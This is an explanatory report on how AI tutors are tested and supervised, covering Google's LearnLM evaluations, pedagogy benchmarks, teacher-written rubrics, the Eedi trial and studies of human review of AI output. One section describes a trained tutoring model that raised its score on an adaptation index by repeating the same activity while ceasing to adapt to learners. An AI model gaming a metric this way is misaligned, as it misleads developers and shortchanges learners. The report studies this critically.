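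At the next stage, Google recruited outside educators with advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors to play the learners. *LearnLM* gives their number as 186 in one place and 168 in another. Each educator picked a scenario and talked to two AI tutors in turn, LearnLM and a rival, without knowing which was which. Both tutors received the same instructions, material and first message, and each conversation had to run to at least ten messages. This produced 2,360 conversations.

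A separate group of educators (248 or 228, depending on the page) read the transcripts and made 10,192 assessments. About three people reviewed each pair of conversations. They scored each tutor on 29 questions under five headings: managing cognitive load, inspiring active learning, deepening metacognition (learners' awareness of their own thinking), stimulating curiosity, and adapting to the learner. They then chose the better tutor of the two. On Google's preference scale, they favoured LearnLM over OpenAI's GPT-4o by 31% and over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%. LearnLM's lead was particularly large on active learning, metacognition and curiosity.

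The team that trained the model also chose these headings and wrote the scenarios. The result could still be right, since the reviewers were free to prefer a rival and sometimes did. But a company that believed a clear explanation often works better than a question would have written a different test, and LearnLM might have done worse on it. When the educators playing learners preferred another model, they were slightly more likely to mention clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation. The team accepted part of this criticism and wrote that it needed to work with a wider range of people to make the rubric suit all learners and earn educators' trust.

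### The arena for learning

In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), the same team used this method to compare its model with those of other companies. 189 educators played learners in 1,333 match-ups, each made up of two conversations with different tutors. The scenario bank again held 49 situations. Then 206 experts made 4,306 assessments of the transcripts. Excluding ties, they preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of its match-ups.

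The team turned these choices into a ranking with the formula that reward models use. Gemini won 81.8% of its decided match-ups against GPT-4o, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.5. It won 61.0% against ChatGPT-4o, the version tuned for OpenAI's chatbot, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.45. A ranking like this cannot show that different tutors suit different learners.

The educators who had played the learners, however, rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their goal. In the earlier test, too, they had seen no substantial difference between LearnLM and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the reviewers had. Google's explanation is that what students find helpful often differs from sound teaching. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but disapproved of it as a tutor.

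Another possible explanation is that the LearnLM reviewers answered questions on Google's headings for each transcript before they compared the two tutors, which may have made them give more weight to those qualities. Neither test can separate the two explanations, because no real pupils took part. The LearnLM reviewers judged that the "learner" had followed the scenario in 93.2% of transcripts, but a real pupil has no scenario to follow and may leave.

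The team also worked with Ghana's education ministry to collect 2,000 pupil answers to open-ended questions, then had the models mark them with the official rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o both gave the right mark 84.1% of the time. This test measured how well Google's model applied criteria that Google had not set, and a ministry could run the same test on any product it was considering.

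Google does not appear to have published a later round of the arena, and the companies have since replaced all the models in it. Google has nevertheless used the result on its LearnLM web page to call Gemini 2.5 "the leading model for learning". The arena team called for randomised trials with students, and the Eedi trial in British schools followed.

### Tests that a program can mark

Expert ratings cost too much to repeat for every new model, so developers and researchers also want tests that a program can mark. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the organisation AI-for-Education built from multiple-choice questions in tests that Chile's education ministry set for practising teachers between 2017 and 2023. The results affect teachers' careers, and those who fail twice can lose their jobs. The team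 extracted 9,978 questions from 192 test papers and translated them. One expert in teaching then chose and checked 1,143, of which 223 concern special educational needs.

In one question, a preschool teacher wants to know whether children can describe the properties of natural objects. The correct choice is the child who rubs some seeds in her hands and says, "Prickly". In mid-2025, the 97 models tested on the general questions scored between 28% and 89%. The best current models probably score higher. Lelièvre and colleagues expected the test might eventually be useful mainly for smaller models that run offline.

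Chilean officials and examiners decided what counts as good teaching in this test, and one expert made the final selection. Their questions cover what a teacher should know, but a model can answer them correctly without applying that knowledge when it tutors. Each question also needs one right answer, so a question about whether to let a pupil move on would have to describe the pupil in enough detail for every examiner to agree. Teachers often lack that detail in class.

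Other tests use written rubrics. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. MathTutorBench draws on real dialogues between teachers and students and uses trained models to score mathematical expertise, support for understanding and the quality of guidance. TutorBench is a large set of tutoring exchanges in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its rubrics are based on research into learning and cover skills such as explaining clearly and diagnosing misconceptions. Both tests mostly judge each reply on its own, without following what the learner does next.

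Who writes the rubric matters more when a program applies it, because no human scorer is there to notice that it doesn't fit. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a test for medical conversations, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 yes-or-no criteria, each for one conversation, and AI models then checked the replies against them, according to Lelièvre and colleagues. Teachers could write criteria for individual pupils in the same way. For a pupil who guessed, a teacher might write "asks how the pupil got the answer", and for one who explained every step, "lets the pupil move on". Criteria like these would reflect differences between pupils that a general rubric averages out.

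Niousha and colleagues tested how much a general rubric misses. A large programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, used one AI tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. Both ran on GPT-4 and commented on code that had failed a check. The later tutor also had an instructor-written list of common misconceptions and had to pick out the likely ones before replying. Another model, GPT-4.1, marked the tutors' messages on eight criteria from earlier research.

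The later tutor did slightly better on most criteria. For example, 98.2% of its messages identified a mistake, compared with 94.2% of the earlier tutor's, and every message from both tutors met the standard for tone. The researchers then examined students' code changes and found that students acted on 81% to 86% of the later tutor's sentences, depending on the assignment, and on 64% to 74% of the earlier tutor's. Students' ratings of how helpful the feedback was also matched what they did with it more closely than they matched the scores on the eight criteria.

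The instructors' list may well explain the gap, but different year groups used the two tutors, and students can find feedback helpful without learning from it. On one of the five assignments, students applied the earlier tutor's advice correctly slightly more often.

| Test | Who chose the qualities | Who wrote the situations | Who played the learner | Who scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LearnLM* | Google's team | Google's team, after collecting requests | Educators | Other educators |
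| *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* | Google's team | Google's team, with input from teachers and partners | Educators | Experts in teaching |
| Lelièvre and colleagues | Chilean exam bodies | Chilean exam bodies; one expert selected | Nobody | A program with an answer key |
| Niousha and colleagues | Earlier researchers | Nobody; students brought their own code | Real students | GPT-4.1 |

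### Criteria that teachers wrote

In June 2025, researchers at Stanford University asked teachers to write the criteria themselves. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) describes the two-day meeting, which brought together 61 American mathematics educators from 22 states, 50 of them classroom teachers. More than 300 people had applied, and the organisers chose a group with varied schools, roles and views of AI. On the first day, participants discussed their values as teachers, heard short talks on how language models work, and tried ChatGPT on a classroom problem they chose. On the second day, each had ten minutes to draft a rubric describing good and poor performance, which they then revised in discussion.

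Arguing with colleagues helped teachers clarify some criteria, an opportunity that online raters filling in someone else's form don't have. At one table, a teacher called John asked ChatGPT for a problem about fair wages in Mexico and complained that it had invented the figures. His colleague Pamela replied that most mathematics problems are made up. John explained that real figures existed and the tool should have used them. Another colleague, Sarah, suggested asking for the source, which helped a little, and John concluded that a good tool would give its sources the first time.

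The researchers collected rubrics from 55 teachers and sorted the rubrics' 211 criteria into 18 kinds. The table lists some of the most common kinds and a few rare ones beside the five headings in LearnLM's rubric.

| Teachers' criterion | Teachers who included it, out of 55 | Closest heading in LearnLM's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Shows its sources, reasons and limits | 27 | None |
| Is accurate | 26 | None |
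| Is accessible to all learners | 26 | Adapting to the learner |
| Offers flexible options | 24 | None |
| Knows the class, curriculum and constraints | 23 | Adapting to the learner, in part |
| Fits pupils' culture and community | 23 | Adapting to the learner, in part |
| Saves effort | 20 | None |
| Makes pupils do the hard thinking | 20 | Inspiring active learning |
| Engages and motivates | 12 | Stimulating curiosity |
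| Leaves the teacher in control | 8 | None |
| Suggests better ways to teach | 6 | None |

LearnLM's headings describe what happens between a tutor and a learner. The teachers also asked whether they could rely on the tool and fit it into a particular class. One rubric described a good tool as one that "openly says 'I don't know' somewhat frequently". The difference is partly because the teachers were judging AI tools in general, including those that help teachers prepare lessons, and because Google checks accuracy in other tests. But a tutor could do well under all five headings and still fail many of these teachers' rubrics.

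The teachers' criteria also conflicted with each other. They wanted material tailored to each pupil but equal treatment for all pupils, and fine control over the output but quick results. A company that averages such criteria into one score has to decide how much each counts, so the company again decides what good tutoring is.

Demszky and colleagues regard the rubrics as first drafts, since many participants wanted more time. Most participants (74%) also rated themselves as not sceptical of AI. The teachers had full control over what they wrote, but no company had promised to use it. The researchers have published the criteria and suggest that developers attend future meetings to listen. For school AI tutors, a similar meeting would need to start from transcripts of conversations with pupils, because an instruction like "saves effort" gives little guidance on when the tutor should stop asking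 questions.

### When a better score means a worse tutor

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz trained a model to score higher on their index of how well a tutor adapts to learners, but educators rated its plans well below the originals. This was mostly because of how the index calculates scores, and many other rubrics calculate them the same way.

The tutor made five choices for each of the five activities in a plan. Eleven tables gave every choice a mark for a given kind of learner, and the score was the average of all 25 marks. If c is the description of the learner and s(a, c) is the average mark for activity a, the score of a plan is:

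score = [s(a₁, c) + s(a₂, c) + s(a₃, c) + s(a₄, c) + s(a₅, c)] / 5

Because c is the same for all five activities, the same activity maximizes every term, so the plan with the highest score repeats that activity five times. Suppose that for one beginner, practice scores 0.6, an explanation 0.4 and a new application 0.2. A sensible plan of one explanation, three rounds of practice and one application gets (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.48, while five rounds of practice get 0.60. Improving the marks in the tables would not change this, because some activity would still have the highest mark.

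The trained model repeated its choices in every plan, even for 200 learners it had not seen in training. For one of the five choices, the type of thinking the activity required, it gave all 200 learners repeated practice. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, about what an uninformed choice would get. The overall score rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because the other choices improved. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the tutor had become better at adapting, and would have missed that it no longer adapted the type of thinking to the learner.

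The researchers tried to repair the index by letting the imaginary learner progress during the plan. The trained model's advantage over the original plans shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 but did not reverse, and the new scores matched the educators' judgement no better. People reading the learner descriptions might have noticed another flaw in the index. Several marks depended on how far the learner had progressed towards mastery, but the descriptions included too little information about this for either model to do much better than guess.

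The trained model's stock phrases are one reason for caution about the size of the drop in ratings. Two others are that the raters were graduate students with education degrees and that no one rated the plans the model wrote before training. But the model's scores and variety before training were almost the same as Gemini's, so the training most likely caused the repetition.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz argue that the rubrics companies and researchers use for AI tutors, including LearnLM's, have the same weakness. This is convincing for rubrics that a program applies to one reply at a time, but less so for LearnLM's test, where educators read the whole conversation and could prefer the other tutor if one kept repeating itself. The paper's most practical suggestion is that anyone who publishes a test should also publish an answer with a perfect score, so teachers can see what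 the test rewards.

### Whether experts' preferences predict learning

All these tests would be more useful if pupils learned most from the tutors that experts prefer, but Google has not claimed to know whether they do. *LearnLM* says it is unclear how well rubric scores translate into learning, and the arena team wrote that the question remained open.

The arena team also gave a reason experts' instincts might mislead them. Leading a pupil by questions works partly because the pupil trusts and respects the teacher. Learners tend to see an AI tutor more as a service, so they may be less willing to tolerate questions. This fits what happened at Eedi, where some pupils wanted to leave when LearnLM tried to explore a topic further. Educators who prefer a tutor that keeps asking questions may be judging it as they would a colleague. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* found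 that pupils learned with LearnLM, but the trial included no rival AI tutor, so it cannot show whether the arena's ranking would hold in a classroom.

Research on human teaching gives a reason to doubt automated versions of expert judgement. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate American mathematics lessons for children aged about nine to eleven on several aspects of teaching, using transcripts. Trained observers had already rated the same lessons from video, and an earlier project had estimated how much each teacher's pupils improved over the year compared with predictions based on their earlier results.

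To compare two sets of ratings, Hardy and Kim took every possible pair of lessons and checked whether both sets put them in the same order. When no ratings are tied, the measure, called Kendall's tau, is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If two sets of ratings agree on 60 pairs out of 100, tau is 0.2. Perfect agreement gives 1, and unrelated ratings give about 0.

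Models whose ratings were closer to the observers' did not match pupils' progress better, and often matched it less well. Giving extra weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge often made the match with progress worse, which is a bad sign for multiple-choice tests like the Chilean one. Changing the model or the wording of the instructions made little reliable difference. These results suggest that a model can learn to give marks similar to the observers' without its marks reflecting whatever in a lesson helps pupils learn. They do not mean that the observers were wrong about the lessons. Estimates of pupils' progress are also imprecise, and rating a transcript is a different job from tutoring.

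The closest thing to a direct comparison for AI tutors is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company Handshake AI. That summer, 2,383 students, mostly aged 18 to 23, sat a test modelled on the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate study. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and sat a second test. The students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos. The average difference between AI and human tutors was 0.58 points, small enough to count as equivalent by the researchers' standard. For the verbal half alone, the researchers could not establish equivalence.

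In a separate study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of lesson plans and practice problems written by the AI models, and clearly favoured Anthropic's models. The students' results were less clear-cut, with a different AI tutor coming first in each of the seven areas of the test. Among the strongest quarter of students in mathematics, four of the five largest average gains came from Google's models. GPT-5.5 Pro produced about the same gain as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cost a twentieth as much.

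The experts read plans while the students worked through whole sessions, so the mismatch is only weak evidence against the experts' preferences. The two groups did agree on one point in mathematics, where students were less likely to dispute the answers to practice problems from the models whose problems the experts preferred. But one of the clearest patterns involved reply speed, which nobody could judge from reading a plan. In mathematics sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains.

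Measuring learning also requires somebody to decide what counts as learning. In StudentBench, former GRE question writers made that decision. Students took the test straight after an hour of tutoring, which favours tutors who prepare students for that kind of test. A ministry that wanted pupils to remember their mathematics a year later, or to enjoy it, would need a different test.

There are few such studies of schoolchildren. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed research on AI in schools and found 20 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect, but none was a high-quality study of pupils in American schools. In a later review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues still call for more research on which approaches have lasting benefits, and for whom. Until there is more, experts' ratings remain one of the few ways to compare tutors quickly,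 so it matters who the experts are and what questions they answer.

### What companies can show schools

Schools that buy a product can see little of this testing. *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a brief by EdReports, which reviews teaching materials, examined what ten American providers of teaching materials and software say publicly about their AI features. The ten were four large publishers, three medium-sized ones and three companies that began with digital products. One of them cited a third-party evaluation of student outcomes for its AI tool, but EdReports does not say whether those outcomes improved.

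Two of the companies named an independent evaluator for their AI feature. One had a certificate for its handling of bias and transparency, and the other a rating for learning quality. More often, companies cited research on the product as it was before they added AI, sometimes on the same web page that advertised the new feature. Nearly all used phrases such as "trusted by teachers", but EdReports could almost never tell from the public material how the company had measured that trust.

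Schools have also lost an independent source of advice. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, had rated more than 2,800 educational products for learning quality, but in January 2026 it paused those reviews to concentrate on the risks that AI products pose to children. EdReports found that most other checks also deal with privacy, safety and bias, and found no review of AI features comparable to those for textbooks. Some newer projects, such as one at Boston University, pair companies with researchers who study whether a particular product works, but they do not yet cover enough products for a school to compare tutors.

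All ten companies said in some form that their AI supports teachers and does not replace them, which EdReports groups under "human in the loop". Some described checks built into their products, but EdReports could not establish whether every company had such checks.

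## Teachers checking AI output during use

A company that promises to keep a human in the loop may be giving people a large role or a very small one. The US Department of Education (2023) called for a large role in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning*. Its first recommendation was to keep humans in the loop, and it wanted classroom AI to work like an electric bicycle, which adds power while the rider steers. It wanted teachers to make the moment-to-moment decisions in lessons and to help design, choose and evaluate the tools.

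Companies now mostly use phrases like "human in the loop" to describe what happens once a tool is in use. Google wants its tools to keep "educators in the lead", which Mennuti describes as teachers working out how and when the tools help their class. Eedi announced its trial with Google as a "human-in-the-loop AI collaboration". Either phrase could apply whether teachers rewrite every message or approve them all without reading them.

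### What a reviewer needs

A teacher's check protects a pupil only if the teacher sees the output in time, can tell whether it is right, and has the time and authority to change it. To stop the same fault from recurring, someone also has to correct its cause, which may be the AI tutor's instructions, its source material or the model. An example of such a fault is a pupil who subtracts by equal additions getting 35 for 52 − 27, and the AI tutor drafting advice for decomposition, a different method.

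| Condition | Review works | Review fails |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher sees the output in time | The draft waits until the teacher releases it | The teacher reads it in a report the next day |
| The teacher can judge it | The teacher knows which method the class learned | A supply teacher sees correct arithmetic and approves |
| The teacher has time | The teacher is following two conversations | The teacher is following thirty |
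| The teacher has authority | The teacher can rewrite or withhold the message | The teacher can only give it a low rating |
| The correction reaches the cause | Someone adds "use equal additions" to the instructions | The next pupil gets the same advice |

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, argue that reviewers need a reason to keep paying attention. They distinguish between a person in the loop, without whom the system produces no output, and a person on the loop, who watches a process that runs anyway and can step in. In their view, requiring someone to approve every message does not guarantee oversight, because approvals can become routine and reduce the person to another step in the process.

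### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

In Eedi's 2025 trial, which involved 165 pupils and 17 tutors, the tutors who checked AI drafts had better conditions for doing so than most teachers will have. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform either showed a hint that Eedi had written in advance (91 pupils) or opened a chat (74 pupils). It randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor working alone or to the AI model LearnLM with a tutor checking its drafts. Tutors had to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own.

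Tutors sent 2,691 (74.4%) of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. The median edit changed 59 characters, and 17.7% of edits changed ten or fewer, often to remove an emoji. The researchers used an AI model to sort the edits by apparent motive, then had people, including two expert tutors, check the results.

| Reason for the edit | Share of edits | Approximate number | Example |
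|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | 410 | LearnLM asked a pupil with the right answer to explain it; the tutor gave the explanation instead |
| Clarity | 33.6% | 311 | LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant on a graph; the tutor asked how many students were in the class |
| Tone | 19.5% | 181 | The tutor changed "Okay" to "Great" |

Tutors therefore changed roughly 410 messages to fix one recurring fault, nearly one per session across the 467 supervised sessions in the main analysis. Eedi's *AI in Education #7* reports that the larger edits tended to come at the end of a conversation, when the tutor could tell that the pupil had understood but LearnLM was still asking questions.

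These corrections protected the pupils concerned, but there is no sign that they fixed the cause of the errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports no change to the model or its instructions during the seven weeks, and does not mention using the edits as training data. The platform built the instructions from the same template before every draft. An edit could at most influence later drafts in the same conversation, because LearnLM received the conversation so far. Tutors could rewrite any message but not the template, whose rules on when to let a pupil go were unclear. One clearer sentence in the template might have prevented the need for many of the 410 edits, though nobody tested this.

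The trial's safety figures may undercount errors. The paper reports no harmful drafts and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM gave a pupil's answer as 2 when it was 3, and in another it put a Chinese word for "triangle" in an English sentence. Tutors corrected all five before the pupils saw them. The paper refers to auditing every draft, but the search for errors it describes covered the messages tutors had edited, so any error a tutor approved by mistake would be among the 2,691 others. The trial therefore doesn't show how many errors the tutors missed. Independent teachers could have estimated that by reading a random sample of the approved messages.

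Eedi also made a rough estimate of how much time supervision takes. After the trial, six tutors worked through simulated sessions while six others played pupils and started a new chat every minute, until the working tutor could no longer keep up. Tutors on their own managed 2.3 chats at once and took 3.9 minutes over each. With LearnLM they managed 3.5 at once, at 5.1 minutes each. The number of chats a tutor can handle in an hour is:

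chats per hour = 60 × chats at once / minutes per chat

This gives about 35 chats an hour for a tutor alone and 41 with LearnLM. At the trial's typical eight turns per chat, a tutor handling 41 chats an hour has about 11 seconds per turn to read the pupil's message, read the draft and decide. That was the most these experienced tutors could manage, and the trial usually ran slower, but a company looking for savings would want to work near that pace.

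### What the supervision added

Pupils did well with supervised LearnLM. The table gives the success rates that the researchers estimated after allowing for pupils' earlier results.

| Pupils who answered correctly | Hint only | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
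| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row drew the most attention, because a new topic is the best available test of whether pupils' learning lasted beyond the chat. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a large gain. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. They looked only at pupils who went on to the next unit the same day, and the result may not hold for other tutors. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports a study that found AI tutoring fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

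The trial had no group of pupils who used LearnLM without a tutor checking it, so it cannot show what the checking added. FutureEd's *From the Field* notes that a human tutor reviewed LearnLM's replies, but still says the results suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

The checking may have helped in ways the counts do not measure, such as by keeping frustrated pupils from giving up, but it may also have done some harm. Bibi Groot, who led the trial for Eedi, suspects that LearnLM did better than human tutors because it made pupils explain their thinking, while the human tutors quickly found the misconception and fixed it. If Groot is right, some of the 410 pacing edits removed the kind of question that helped pupils on the next topic. The tutors used expert judgement to decide when a pupil was ready to leave, but nobody checked those decisions against what the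 pupil learned afterwards. Letting some drafts through unedited would have shown whether the edits helped, but Google and Eedi had good reason to be careful with an untested tutor and children aged 13 to 15.

A larger trial in 2026 has the same gap. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 pupils in ten schools, divided into four groups: ready-made material, a human tutor alone, an AI tutor that knows the question and the likely misconception, and an AI tutor that also knows the pupil's history. A human tutor reviews every message from both AI tutors. The plan in Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) corrects two weaknesses of the first trial by keeping each pupil in one group throughout and ending with an independent standardised test. But the researchers designed the trial mainly to compare the two AI groups and find out how much knowing the pupil's history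 helps. Eedi expected results by September 2026 and does not appear to have published them yet.

Eedi plans to reduce this checking by moving towards an AI tutor that runs independently, with a human moderator who gets an alert when a conversation goes off track. The reason is cost. Eedi estimated that a supervised session cost £0.861, of which the model accounted for less than half a penny, against £0.997 for a human tutor alone. Using a supervised AI tutor therefore saves about 14% of the cost of a human tutor, and removing the human tutor from the session would save nearly all of it.

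Whether alerts can replace checking depends on the fault. A program can easily detect rude words or a pupil who has stopped replying. The most common fault in 2025 was that LearnLM did not detect when a pupil was ready to move on. A system with this fault will not raise an alert about it unless a separate program checks for it. That program might count the questions a tutor asks after a right answer, but someone would have to decide how many are too many.

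### Marking and written feedback

When AI marks or comments on written work, pupils are not waiting for an immediate reply, so a teacher can in principle read all the AI's output before handing it back, but finding the time is difficult. *Relief or displacement?* (2025) lists checking output and refining prompts among the new kinds of work that AI has brought teachers, though many say it saves them hours.

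Research on AI marking mostly compares the machine's marks with teachers' marks, and seldom counts how often a teacher who has the machine's mark in front of them changes it. It is still possible to work out what the checking has to achieve. If n is the number of answers, e the share the AI marks wrongly, s the share the teacher rereads and d the chance that the teacher notices a wrong mark when rereading, then on average:

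wrong marks left = n × e × (1 − s × d)

In the test Google ran with Ghana's education ministry, the two leading models of 2025 gave the right mark 84.1% of the time, so e was 0.159. A class of 30 would get about 4.8 wrong marks. The values of d below are invented.

| What the teacher does | s | d | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 4.8 |
| Rereads 10 answers very carefully | 1/3 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
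| Rereads all 30 quickly | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Rereads all 30 very carefully | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Only the last row comes close to what parents probably imagine when a school says a teacher checks the marks, and it takes about as long as marking by hand. Better models lower e, which improves every row. But they may also lower d, because a teacher who has agreed with the last 50 marks has little reason to read the next one closely. Seeing the machine's mark first may also lower d. A teacher who marks a few answers before looking at the machine's marks avoids this and can estimate e for that class.

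Teachers cannot catch every fault by reading each comment carefully. A wrong correction, such as the unnecessary comma that England's trial marking tool recommended, is visible in a single piece of work, but unequal treatment of pupils is not. Eedi describes a Stanford study in which an AI writing tool with information on pupils' gender and ethnicity gave Black pupils more praise and softer feedback than white pupils. Each comment might look kind and sensible to the teacher approving it, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared comments on similar essays by different pupils. Few teachers have time to do that, but a company or an education authority could do it for thousands of essays.

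This fault is easier to prevent than to catch. Eedi says it now gives its tutor information about what pupils know but not their name, age, gender or ethnicity. The template for the 2025 trial included the pupil's first name and year group, and a name alone can suggest gender and ethnicity. Leaving out the name protects every pupil and takes no reviewing time, but Eedi makes that decision, not the tutors.

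### Reviewing conversations afterwards

Faas and colleagues studied what reviewing is like as a regular job by following eight tutors on a German university's statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with weekly exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write comments on how the assistant should have behaved. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the term, so nobody could have checked them all live.

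The tutors commented on replies that students had already read, so their comments could only improve later replies. The lecturer wanted to see how good the comments were, and how they might change the assistant, before students used the changed version. The researchers therefore updated the assistant only once, in the ninth week, when they turned the recurring complaints into new system instructions, mainly to keep explanations short and give away less in hints.

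The tutors found the work manageable but dull, and one compared it to a chore. Not knowing whether their comments made any difference bothered them most. One complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. They also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed making opposite judgements about the same thing in two chats.

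After six weeks of this, the researchers gave the reviewing software a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors, replies to the tutors' comments, and a way to message students directly. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page most. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. One used the student message box to send corrections meant for the AI.

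Faas and colleagues conclude that some of these problems are unrelated to software. Tutors who contradict each other need an agreed standard and someone to set it and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, the decision falls to whichever tutor opens the conversation. The same is true of pacing at Eedi, where 17 tutors each decided when a pupil had answered enough questions.

The study is small, the tutors were mostly computing students, and they had only about three weeks with the new software. Still, it is one of the few studies to follow reviewers for a whole term, and it makes a useful comparison with Eedi. Eedi's tutors could protect the pupil they were working with but could not change the instructions, while the statistics tutors changed the instructions once but could do little for the student whose conversation they were reading.

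### Teachers checking their own AI material

Teachers who prepare lessons with AI are in a stronger position because they know the class and can read and change everything before a pupil sees it. Two studies from 2026 found that teachers used this freedom very differently.

Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, recorded seven American mathematics teachers using ChatGPT to rewrite textbook problems around their pupils' interests. The teachers wrote 143 problems with 558 prompts. After the opening request for each problem, they used the other 415 prompts to change the result or look something up. The table shows the main kinds, and some prompts count in more than one row.

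| What the teacher wanted | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A specific reference, which the teacher chose | 105 | Calling the video game Mario Kart |
| A specific reference, which ChatGPT was to choose | 99 | A brand name for the bags of chips |
| Realistic numbers or quantities | 92 | No half coins |
| A realistic setting | 64 | Something a 12-year-old would buy, instead of curtain rods |
| Ideas or facts | 45 | The average price of sneakers |
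| Easier reading | 27 | Fewer words |
| The right mathematical difficulty | 16 | Decimals, as in the original problem |
| Nothing inappropriate or biased | 9 | A different influencer, without a public scandal |

Most of these faults would pass a check for correct mathematics. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* describes another case, in which ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, proposed a game made of square blocks for a lesson on radius and diameter. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a model still has no information about a particular class's interests unless somebody provides it.

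Pupils rated about a third of the problems for how interesting they were and how well they matched the pupils' own interests. Despite the teachers' care, the average rating was 2.5 out of 5. Many pupils wanted a particular game or character, but the teachers had to write for a whole class.

The study probably shows more checking than usual, since the teachers were paid volunteers and two researchers sat with them and asked for their reasons. It also shows how much work checking takes. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* reports Walkington saying that adapting the output had not become less work over three years, even with training. One likely reason is that a correction applies only to the problem at hand, so a teacher who removes half a coin from one problem may have to do it again in the next. Walkington and colleagues suggest that teachers could instead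 give instructions, examples and feedback to a system that writes problems for pupils directly, which would let a correction carry over to later problems.

Teachers seem to have checked much less in the other study, a trial that Alp Sungu ran in a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that it covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks. Some teachers received a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum, which they used mostly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. The others taught as usual.

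Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports that motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, about enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 46th percentile. Average exam results did not change. But *Efficient ≠ Good*, by Kirschner, reports that pupils of the weaker teachers scored 0.129 standard deviations lower in exams and 0.183 lower in confidence, while pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm.

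Kirschner also reports that the median conversation with the assistant contained just two teacher prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that teachers usually accepted the first or second result. Sungu suspects that strong teachers rework the output while weaker ones use it unchanged. Sungu also suspects that pupils find the uniform result duller than material in their teacher's own voice.

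This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The researchers did not watch lessons or analyse the materials, and teachers may have edited them outside the chat window. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial compares one assistant with whatever teachers chose. Even so, teachers with the assistant decided which worksheets to use and were free to change them, and on average their pupils were still worse off than pupils in the comparison group.

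The result for weaker teachers seems to contradict research on live tutoring. Fesler and colleagues conclude from their review that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors, as it was with Tutor CoPilot. The results may differ because a finished worksheet is harder to judge than a short reply. Tutor CoPilot offered tutors a few short replies in the middle of a conversation, and they could tell from the pupil's next message whether their choice had worked. A teacher with a finished worksheet has more to read and may not find out that it was poor until the exam, if at all.

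### Blame without control

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds two problems. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they tend to defer to the algorithm or override it in the wrong cases. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms acceptable, since officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it.

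Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system is involved in an accident, the nearest human, such as an operator or reviewer, absorbs the blame. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Two of the examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the automation had limited what the operators could understand and control.

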